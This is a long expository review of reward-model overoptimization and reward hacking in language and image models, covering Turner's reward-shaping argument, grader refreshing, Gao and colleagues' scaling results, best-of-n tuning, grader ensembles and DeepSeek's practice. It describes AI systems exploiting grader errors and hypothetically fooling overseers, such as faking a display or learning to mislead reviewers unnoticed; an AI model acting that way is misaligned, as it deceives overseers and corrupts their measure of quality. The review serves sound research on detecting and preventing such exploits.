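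A searching agent makes each decision by considering many plans, working out what grade each would get and carrying out the one with the highest grade. This is like best-of-n with n as large as the agent can manage, except that the agent can also look for errors deliberately. The grader has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, because one bad plan with a high enough grade will beat all the good ones. Turner is 95 percent confident that graders for real-world tasks will have such errors, since the number of possible inputs is enormous and the agent may be far smarter than the people who built the grader.

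A trained agent may never compute a grade at all. The grader affects it only by changing its weights. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update after the generator samples an answer y is

change in weights = learning rate × (score of y − baseline) × gradient of log p(y)

Here p(y) is the generator's current probability of producing y, and the baseline is typically the average score of recent samples. The gradient is the direction of change that makes y more likely, so the update makes y more likely if its score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Scores of answers that the run never samples don't enter the calculation, so changing all of them and repeating the run with the same random draws would produce identical trained weights.

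A grader can be much less robust for training than for exhaustive search. A training run that samples a million answers uses a million scores, while an exhaustive search of 100-token answers, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would need the right score for all 10^500 of them. An exhaustive search also finds every top-scoring exploit, however rare, whereas a training run usually misses a very rare one unless milder versions lead towards it.

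Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by rewarding it for lifting its front paws. The early treats lead the dog towards the trick, even though it gets them for a simpler movement.

The common shorthand is that training maximizes reward. Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares this shorthand to Newtonian mechanics and the update-by-update account to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. The shorthand works well when a run samples widely enough to find the highest-scoring outputs, and badly when it cannot find them.

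Turner illustrates the difference with an AI that learns to find gold coins in mazes. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI appears to have reached a coin. The AI could fool the person by replacing the window with a display showing a convincing video. But if it never does so in training, and training teaches it to want gold coins, it has no reason to install a false display later, even though doing so would earn reward.

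Turner also writes out the reply he expects from Evan Hubinger, who helped formulate the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment". Hubinger accepted it as a reasonable representation of his view. According to the reply, the false display is indeed harmless if training produces an AI that wants gold coins, but in practice the trainer would need more reward data to rule out an AI that also wants silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

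Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed an intermediate standard in comments on a draft of Turner's essay. Under this standard, the reward should track what people want in the states the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ. This allows errors in states the agent cannot reach and errors it cannot predict. The standard gets stricter as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent can reach more states and predict more of the grader's mistakes.

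Turner cites people as evidence, because the brain's reward system helps to form human values even though it is easy to exploit. A 1986 journal article described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation pleasurable, spent whole days on it and neglected her family and hygiene. Most people whose values grew out of a similar reward system care about their families and never look for such an electrode, so an exploitable reward can still produce good values. The woman's case also shows that this outcome depends heavily on the exploit staying out of reach.

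### Errors that training does meet

The argument from unsampled outputs does not apply to errors that the generator samples. The chatbot's confident wrong answers make up 2 percent of its outputs, so a run of a million samples would include about 20,000 of them even if training did not make them more common.

The harm from such errors depends largely on whether they are systematic. Suppose the grader wrongly adds one point to 2 percent of answers. If it picks those answers at random, every answer's expected score rises by the same 0.02 points. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the average update, so the errors only make training noisier. If the extra point always goes to confident wrong answers, those updates all push the weights in the same direction. The chatbot may also generalize beyond the sampled cases and learn, for example, to sound confident on every question it cannot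 answer.

Critics of Turner's argument conclude that training replaces one risk with another. An agent that searches for high grades may trick its grader, while an agent that has learned its own goals from grades may have learned the wrong ones and will then use all its intelligence to pursue them. For example, if the person grading cannot tell gold from brass, the AI may learn to want yellow metal, and the outcome can be bad even if the AI never fools anyone. A developer who prefers training to search would therefore have to show that wrong goals are a smaller risk than a tricked grader.

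The best answer on Turner's side is that learned goals can tolerate some error. A chatbot whose goal is to give correct answers, but which slightly favours confident ones, will still be correct most of the time. It also has no reason to look for cases in which that preference misleads it, whereas an agent that searches for high grades looks for the grader's errors. The critics accept this when the error leaves the main goal intact, but not when training has replaced that goal with another, such as sounding correct. They add that even under search a grader doesn't have to be perfect, if the agent cannot find its remaining errors.

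Both sides can therefore agree that a grader used for training should be right about the outputs that training produces. Turner accepts that, other things being equal, developers should reward good behaviour and penalize bad, and expects early and middle training to matter most. The two sides still disagree about how demanding this requirement is. Some grader errors involve strange inputs that only a deliberate search would find, such as a meaningless string that happens to score well. Others involve ordinary situations that the grader's data did not cover. For example, if the company launches a new product, customers will ask about it and the chatbot will try out answers, even if nothing in the system is searching for the grader's mistakes.

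### Refreshing the grader during training

A developer can retrain the grader during training, using reviewers' labels on new outputs from the current generator. If training has made an exploit common, reviewers will probably see it and mark it down, and the next version of the grader will then stop rewarding it. On this argument, each version only has to withstand the optimization that takes place before the next one replaces it, so it doesn't have to be right about every possible output. A less robust grader needs more frequent labeling, which costs more, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

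Suppose, for example, that an exploit appears in 1 in 100,000 of the base model's outputs and that each round of training gives it an advantage of 1β, which multiplies its odds by 2.7. If the grader never changed, the exploit would appear in 18 percent of outputs after ten rounds. Now suppose reviewers read 300 new outputs after every second round, and a single sighting is enough to correct the grader. They will probably miss the exploit after round two, when it is still rarer than 1 in 10,000. By the end of round six, when it has reached 0.4 percent, they have a 75 percent chance of having found it. By the end of round eight, when it has reached 2.9 percent, they will almost certainly have found it, after reading 1,200 outputs in all. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it before training, they would have had to read about 300,000.

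Gleave agrees that new human feedback helps but thinks it could fail if the main system finds exploits faster than people can correct them, or if it learns to trick the people as well. The second problem already exists in the chatbot example, where the grader overrates confident answers because the reviewers did. More labels from the same reviewers would preserve the error, so the company would need reviewers who check the facts.

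How quickly the grader can be corrected depends on how much it learns from each label. Suppose 20 features of style can mislead it, alone or in any combination. Twenty corrections are enough if each one teaches the grader to ignore one feature, but it could need about a million if each one fixes only one exact combination. In that case, the developer might do better to drop the grader and have people score the generator's outputs directly.

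Supporters of refreshing point out that RLHF already works in commercial products with an affordable number of labels, and that larger models have tended to learn more from each label. Sceptics reply that success on tasks people can judge is weak evidence of success on harder ones. A model that must surpass human performance may need much more training, and people may be unable to recognize its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also cites work in which language models remained exploitable after significant adversarial training, which repeatedly trains a model on inputs that fooled it. Refreshing a grader is similar, so it may also leave some exploits.

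A temporary error could have lasting effects too. Once training has rewarded misleading answers, later penalties might remove the habit or might teach the chatbot to mislead in ways that reviewers miss. A developer could reduce this risk by correcting the grader each time reviewers find an exploit, restoring a checkpoint of the generator from before the exploit spread, and repeating that part of the training. The final generator would then never have been rewarded for an exploit that the reviewers caught. The extra computing and labelling would also show roughly how much work the grader's lack of robustness adds. But if the developer repeats the process until reviewers approve, exploits that fool the reviewers will remain, which is the same problem as consulting an auditing tool too often.

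Refreshing the grader also assumes that the developer can tolerate some bad outputs before the next correction. This is usually true for a customer-service chatbot that is still in training, but not when a single output could do irreversible damage. A filter that guards against such an output can't correct a false accept in a later round, so it may need a more robust grader than training does.

### Where the positions make different predictions

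Experiments can measure how often training runs sample outputs that exploit a grader's errors. If Turner is right, a grader with known exploits can often train a good model, even when a direct search for high-scoring outputs easily finds those exploits. If Gleave is right, they will turn up regularly in training, and more often as generators become more capable or gain more access to the grader. The same grader should also be more reliable as an occasional check than as a training signal.

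Another test is to examine what a model learns from the grading errors it encounters in training. If the critics are right, systematic errors will affect its behaviour on questions not sampled in training, while random errors of the same frequency will mostly slow learning. Turner's position is compatible with some of this, but it implies that a model will not usually go on to seek new ways of raising its grade. An experimenter could check this by giving a trained model an easy, unfamiliar way to fool its grader and seeing whether the model uses it.

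If the argument for refreshing is correct, a regularly updated grader will prevent overoptimization that a frozen copy would cause, and the number of human labels needed will remain affordable on harder tasks. If Gleave's worries are correct, that number will rise steeply, or true quality will fall while the reviewers continue to approve.

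## Experiments that select and train against the same grader

The most direct way to compare selection with training is to optimize the same generator against the same grader by both methods and measure true quality throughout. Human ratings usually cost too much for this because each measurement needs many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

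### A large grader in place of people

The large model, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and its score was defined as true quality. The experiment had four steps.

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers trained graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
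4. They optimized the 1.2-billion-parameter model against each grader, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the grader's score and the gold score.

They shifted the scores so that the base generator averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point was one standard deviation.

In one example from the best-of-n runs, a grader with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one it scored highest was "A sponge", with a grader score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, the highest was a passage about tornadoes, with a grader score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, the highest described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" and had a gold score of 0.55, above that of "A sponge".

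The gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how much a small grader differs from a large one, so it misses the large one's own errors, including any learned from human reviewers. Such a test would not detect the chatbot's bias towards confident answers, which came from its reviewers.

### The two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many questions, true quality followed a simple curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base generator:

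best-of-n: true quality = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method and grader. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty in the training objective. Roughly, α reflects how much the first steps improve true quality, and β reflects how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

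Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak. The gain falls back to zero where the bracket equals zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
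| True quality at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain gone at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Suppose that true quality under best-of-n peaks at 2.5 nats, which is about n = 32. It then falls back to the base generator's level at 10 nats, or about n = 60,000. A developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three loses very little quality.

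The best-of-n formula correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Noise in the grader could explain part of the shortfall. Suppose that its score equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much true quality:

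variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of each point gained in the grader's score is a real improvement. True quality would therefore keep rising indefinitely, but in the experiment it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to outputs unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the grader's training data, so the grader keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

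### Larger graders, more data and a KL penalty

Larger graders gave higher peaks, and both coefficients for best-of-n changed smoothly with grader size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant while β fell as the grader grew. The peak occurs where the square root of the KL divergence is e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β moves it much further out. If a fall in β raised α/β from 2 to 2.5, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to 20 and become about a third higher.

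More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, graders of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as much new data brought a large improvement.

The researchers also suspected that two graders with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their mix of size and data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If this is true, ordinary test scores are a usable guide to robustness among graders of one family that learned from the same source. Test scores predicted much less for the more varied graders that Malik and colleagues compared in training.

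A KL penalty raised the grader's score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other training runs. Their algorithm already discourages large changes from one update to the next, which slows the model's drift even without a penalty.

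A larger generator did not exploit the grader more. The generator with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's, with almost the same gap between the grader's score and the gold score. This is weak evidence against Gleave's expectation that more capable generators will find more exploits, because it comes from only two sizes of a 2022 model. According to the study, its curves may also break down for systems able to manipulate a grader deliberately.

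The training curve also allows a rough estimate of what refreshing the grader is worth. Suppose a developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, trains a new grader before each round, and every round follows the same curve. The total gain is then

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is now k times as far away and k times as high. This cannot hold for every k, because enough rounds would then give unlimited quality. The formula also assumes that distances add up from round to round and that each new grader is as good as the first. Gao and colleagues derived it but did not run the experiment. Even on these assumptions, refreshing the grader affects only the β term, so the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise remains.

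### How far each method goes

Training needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve true quality, and also much more to degrade it. This doesn't show that training is safer, because KL divergence ignores the direction in which the model moves, and a training run can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the grader's score nor true quality.

When compared at the same grader score, however, training and best-of-n lost similar amounts of true quality. Training had a larger gap between score and quality at first, but later reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-n. These results don't suggest that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at turning a grader's score into real improvement.

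That complicates the simple ranking in which training needs the more robust grader. In this experiment, the difference in how robust the grader had to be came largely from how far each method was pushed. Best-of-n is hard to push far because doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, and the developer must generate the extra drafts for every question. Going from 10 nats to 20 would take about 1.3 billion drafts per question instead of 60,000. In training without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the divergence. The developer also runs the extra training steps only once, rather than for every question.

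*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) used a task where models write code that draws a picture. It compared the best of N outputs from a model early in training with the best of N from later versions. The later versions led at every N tested, but the lead shrank as N grew. Extrapolating the trend, the study estimated that the lead would vanish only at between 1 million and 100 million outputs, though the exact numbers deserve little weight because the extrapolation is long. An earlier study of mathematics had put the figure at 100 to 1,000, so the number of outputs needed to eliminate the lead from training depends heavily on the task.

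### Why best-of-n usually has a single peak

A developer who uses best-of-n can avoid overoptimization by choosing n well, provided that true quality has only one peak as n grows. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, that true quality changes direction at most once, would guarantee this. The argument for best-of-n is only a few lines long.

Rank the base generator's outputs by score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let q(u) be the average true quality at that position, and q′(u) its slope. Best-of-n returns position u with density n × u^(n−1). Integration by parts then shows that average true quality changes with n at the rate

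∫ q′(u) × u^n × (−log u) du, taken from 0 to 1

The factor after q′(u) is a positive weight that shifts towards the top of the ranking as n grows. A small n therefore averages the slope over a wide range, while a large n uses only the slope among the highest scorers.

Now suppose quality rises up to some position c and falls after it. Dividing the integral by c^n replaces u^n with (u/c)^n and leaves the sign unchanged. As n grows, this factor shrinks below c, where the slope is positive, and grows above c, where the slope is negative. The gains therefore shrink and the losses grow, so the integral can change from positive to negative once but never back.

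As n increases, quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking). Quality can peak partway up the ranking by score without peaking as n increases. For example, if quality rises with score only among the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs, even best-of-2 lowers average quality.

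As a numerical example, suppose q(u) = u − u^100. Quality then rises until about the 95th percentile of the grader's scores and drops to zero at the top. The average quality under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). It is 0.49 for a single output, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, and falls to 0.49 for n = 100 and 0.09 for n = 1,000.

The published theorem covers any bounded true quality, which is too broad. One counterexample is q(u) = u − u^1,000 + u^1,000,000, where quality collapses near the top of the grader's ranking but recovers among the very highest scorers. Average quality is 0.94 at n = 30, 0.06 at n = 30,000 and 0.50 at n = 1 million, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds when true quality has at most one turning point along the grader's ranking. Real graders may often satisfy this condition, but a developer would have to check.

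### Tuning n and softening the choice

To find the best n, a developer needs a sample of outputs scored by both the grader and a trusted measure of quality, perhaps a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, converts the grader's scores to ranks and solves numerically for the n at which the rate of change in expected quality is zero. It needs this calibration only once.

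A second approach keeps n fixed and makes the choice less strict. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Raising λ helps as long as, among the candidates likely to win, higher-scoring candidates still tend to be better. The best λ is where that correlation disappears.

A third variant, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates for each question. If scores are evenly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum of KL-penalized training at the same average score. A developer could use it to preview how training with a given penalty would affect true quality before changing any weights.

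The team first tested these ideas on a grader with a planted fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the highest-scoring answers. When the fault affected only the top 5 percent, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true quality than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

They then repeated the design with a gold model on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. The graders had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Some graders disagreed with the gold model from the start. Tuning can't make such graders useful, but it can identify them, because their best setting was λ = 0, which means ignoring the grader.

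### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Tuning limits how much a developer selects. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to recognize the outputs that the grader is likely to score wrongly. They assume that these are mostly unusual outputs, so they subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the grader's score.

A small network measures familiarity. It is trained to predict the grader's internal activations on ordinary answers from the base generator. Its predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those, so the prediction error serves as the penalty. This method needs prompts but no human labels, and it adds about as much computation as running the grader.

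The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the prediction network was trained only on answers to school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, the largest number of candidates tested. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult problems of many kinds.

| Candidates selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
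|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined score nearly removed the decline and beat the grader's best result by about 3 points. On the two harder sets, using familiarity alone to choose the most typical of 512 answers worked better than using either the combined score or the grader alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, the grader's choices were almost always wrong by the end.

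The features that the network predicts matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues had it predict a random network's activations instead of the grader's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 75 percent. A more accurate prediction network also did slightly worse than a simpler one, apparently because it predicted the features of strange answers well too.

Part of the method's success may come from detecting answers that lack the required format, which a simple rule could also do. In one of their examples, the answer that the grader ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format for the final number. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

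The method also depends on exploits being unusual. The chatbot's confident wrong answers make up 2 percent of its ordinary output, so a network trained on that output would learn to predict them well and give them little or no penalty.

### Averaging several graders

If graders make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others, and a developer can use their average score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this buys. Suppose J graders have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is

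σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as the developer adds graders, but the second approaches ρσ². Averaging J graders is therefore worth as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In a test of real graders, Afrin and Shihab found that four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation any number of similar graders would be worth at most 1.8 independent ones.

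They also bound what best-of-n can lose. Suppose that a developer draws K candidates, and that the averaged errors are sub-Gaussian relative to a normal distribution with variance v. Call the highest-scoring candidate the winner. It won because

winner's quality + winner's error ≥ best candidate's quality + best candidate's error

Rearranging this shows that the quality lost by picking the winner is at most the winner's error minus the best candidate's error. That difference cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K candidates. On average, the largest of K such errors is at most √(2v log K), and the smallest is at least the negative of that. So

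expected loss of quality ≤ 2√(2v log K)

The bound depends on v multiplied by log K, so lowering v by adding graders allows more candidates at the same guaranteed loss. Four graders equivalent to 1.5 independent ones divide v by 1.5, so log K can grow by half. A developer who was content with one grader and 16 candidates could then use 64. With four independent graders, the developer could use 65,536.

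The guarantee is loose, since the actual loss never exceeded 12 percent of the bound in simulations with normally distributed errors. The guarantee also applies to selection from a limited number of candidates and does not cover a generator that keeps changing in response to the graders, as in reinforcement learning. Training can lead the generator to produce outputs on which the graders' errors are larger or more alike than when the developer measured them.

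On real data, the benefit of combining graders was modest. Afrin and Shihab compared every combination of five graders on school mathematics, choosing among up to 32 answers from a small generator. All five together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single graders did. The five together were also clearly better at avoiding inflated scores, which matters to a developer who reports the score as a measure of quality. More elaborate combinations, such as taking the lowest score or weighting by correlation, did not reliably beat the plain average. Differences were hard to detect in this test because the generator solved only 3 percent of the problems in a single attempt.

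Averaging does not remove errors that all the graders share, and their agreement cannot reveal those errors. If every grader overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if the answer were that much better. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases. If the chatbot company trained ten reward models on comparisons by the same reviewers, all ten could favour confident answers, and their agreement would look reassuring. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Afrin and Shihab cite, found that ensembles work better when their members differ before fine-tuning on preferences, but that all members still share some errors.

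### A learned grader in large-scale training

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used exact rules instead of learned graders to reward mathematics, code and logic when it trained a reasoning model at scale. For example, the rules compared a final answer with the known solution or ran a program on test cases. Generators can exploit rules too, but DeepSeek had seen them exploit learned graders in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining those graders would have taken a lot of computing power.

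DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as or instead of the final answer. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company gave them up early in the project because a single step is hard to define in general reasoning and the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge. The company also considered exploitation inevitable when a model supplies the step scores.

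This caution is understandable given the length of the runs. One version, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs in total. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million would appear about five times in such a run even if training never made it more common. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model for its KL penalty with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the generator to its starting point.

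No exact rule can grade general helpfulness, so the company used a learned grader for it. To guard against known biases, the company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall.

Even so, DeepSeek used the grader in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. This shows that optimizing for the grader's score damaged an ability the grader was never meant to measure, but it doesn't by itself show that answers became less helpful. DeepSeek's remedy was to stop early, as Gao and colleagues' curves suggest doing when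 a grader can't be made more robust.

### Gradients through an image grader

Image generators test a grader more severely, because a developer can follow the grader's gradient. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2023, traces the gradient of the grader's score back through these steps to the model's weights. AlignProp, a similar method, saves memory by training only small added modules and recomputing intermediate results, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*.

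The exploits are often easy to see. *GARDO* mentions extreme colour saturation and visual noise. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that generators trained on human-preference graders settled into a few styles and colours. Training on a rule-based test of whether the right objects appear was often worse, with backgrounds simplified or missing. The study trained on several rewards at once to prevent images from scoring higher on one by getting much worse on what another measures.

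Keeping the trained model close to the original generator also helps. *VARD* (2025) reports that its method, which includes a KL penalty, resisted exploitation better than DRaFT and better than the same method without the penalty. The comparison may be unfair to DRaFT, because the experimenters trained all the weights instead of the small added modules that DRaFT normally trains.

Kim and Sim (2026) measured the problem in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* by training on one grader, HPSv2, and checking the images with two others. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a standard set of prompts. ReFL, another gradient method, uses only the late denoising steps.

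| Training method | HPS score (training grader) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT variant | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with flattened grader | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |

With DRaFT and AlignProp, the training score rose, PickScore fell slightly and ImageReward improved, which suggests mild overoptimization at most. ReFL raised the training score much more and also improved both PickScore and ImageReward, so a large rise in the training score is not by itself evidence of exploitation. However, all three graders were trained on human preferences, so this comparison would not reveal any error they share.

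Kim and Sim suspect that gradient methods go wrong where the grader is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image causes a large change in score. During a DRaFT run, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because many things change together over a training run.

The better evidence comes from removing the sharpness. Their method shifts each image slightly in the direction that lowers its score most, makes a similar small change to the generator's weights, and takes the gradient from there. An exploit that depends on a few exact pixel values loses its high score under such a shift, while a good picture keeps most of its score. The grader doesn't need retraining. All three scores improved for every gradient method they tried on this generator. People also tended to prefer the resulting images, but only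 17 took part in that comparison, too few for a firm conclusion.

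## Selection experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Code and mathematics allow a stricter test than a gold model, which can't reveal errors that it shares with the grader. An experimenter lets an imperfect grader choose among a generator's answers, then checks the choice by running a more thorough set of tests or comparing it with a known solution. True quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

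On tasks with checkable answers, producing a correct answer can be much easier than identifying it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 98 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43 percent. How much of this gap a grader can close depends on its errors and on whether the system returns any answer the grader approves or only the one with the highest score.

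### Sending any approved answer

Let p be the chance that a single sample is correct. Let τ be the true-accept rate, the share of correct samples that the grader approves, and f the false-accept rate, the share of wrong samples that it approves. Then

a = τp is the chance that a sample is both correct and approved

s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that a sample is approved

If the samples are independent, the grader rejects all N of them with probability (1 − s)^N. Otherwise the system picks one of the approved samples at random, and each of these is correct with probability a/s, however many others passed. The chance that the system sends a correct answer is therefore

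S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Sending nothing counts as a failure. S_N rises with N but never exceeds a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. The table shows S_N for a grader with τ = 0.9.

| p | f | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 18% | 55% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 18% | 54% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 48% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
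| 0.02 | 0 | 2% | 7% | 25% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 2% | 6% | 13% | 16% | 16% |

With f = 0.1, the ceiling is 69 percent on the easier question but only 16 percent on the harder one. The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

odds that an approved answer is correct = (τ/f) × p/(1 − p)

The grader multiplies the generator's odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, here 9. A ceiling of 90 percent requires odds of 9 to 1, so f must be at most 0.025 when p is 0.2, and at most 0.002 when p is 0.02. Harder questions therefore need a more accurate grader, and developers are most tempted to draw many samples on those questions.

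With few samples, false accepts matter much less. At N = 4 and p = 0.2, a grader with f = 0.01 does almost as well as one that never approves a wrong answer. To see why, compare two graders that approve the same correct samples, one of which also approves some wrong ones. They can lead to different results only if at least one of the N samples is wrong and approved, which happens with probability at most N × f(1 − p). So

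loss from false accepts ≤ N × f(1 − p) ≤ N × f

With f = 0.01 and four samples, the loss is at most 4 percentage points, and in the table it is less than 1. With 64 samples the bound is 64 points, which guarantees very little. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point with 16 samples, the bound requires wrong but approved answers to be rarer than about 6 in 10,000, the same limit the density ratio gave for best-of-16.

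### Blocking followed by resampling

The formula also describes a deployment filter that draws again after it blocks an answer. Suppose 100 customers each ask a question with p = 0.2, and the grader has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the system draws once, 18 customers get a correct answer, 8 get a wrong one and 74 get the standard message. If it keeps drawing until the grader approves an answer, 69 get a correct answer and 31 get a wrong one.

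With the same grader, resampling has multiplied the number of wrong answers by 1/s, or 3.8. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that 1/s is also the average number of draws per question. On questions with p = 0.02, the number of wrong answers would rise from 10 to 84. A grader can therefore be good enough for a system that only blocks answers but too weak for one that retries after every block.

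Mukherjee and colleagues also relate the remaining shortfall to the difference between the two accept rates. Their result implies that resampling until the grader approves an answer raises accuracy above p by p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s. If the grader approves correct and wrong answers equally often, this gain is zero, however many answers the system rejects.

### Unit tests as graders

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the grader, and much larger test suites determined which programs were correct. Like learned graders, unit tests approve some wrong outputs. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained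 only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite, which included decimals.

Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several weak models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. More sampling could not close that gap, because it does not change the chance that a given wrong program passes.

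The researchers then penalized wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free. The best number was often below ten, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

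Differences in task difficulty explain why this seems to conflict with the formula for S_N, in which the wrong share of approved answers does not depend on N. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The paper's appendix models this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B: 58 percent of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests approve every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, each further attempt would add the following results per 100 tasks.

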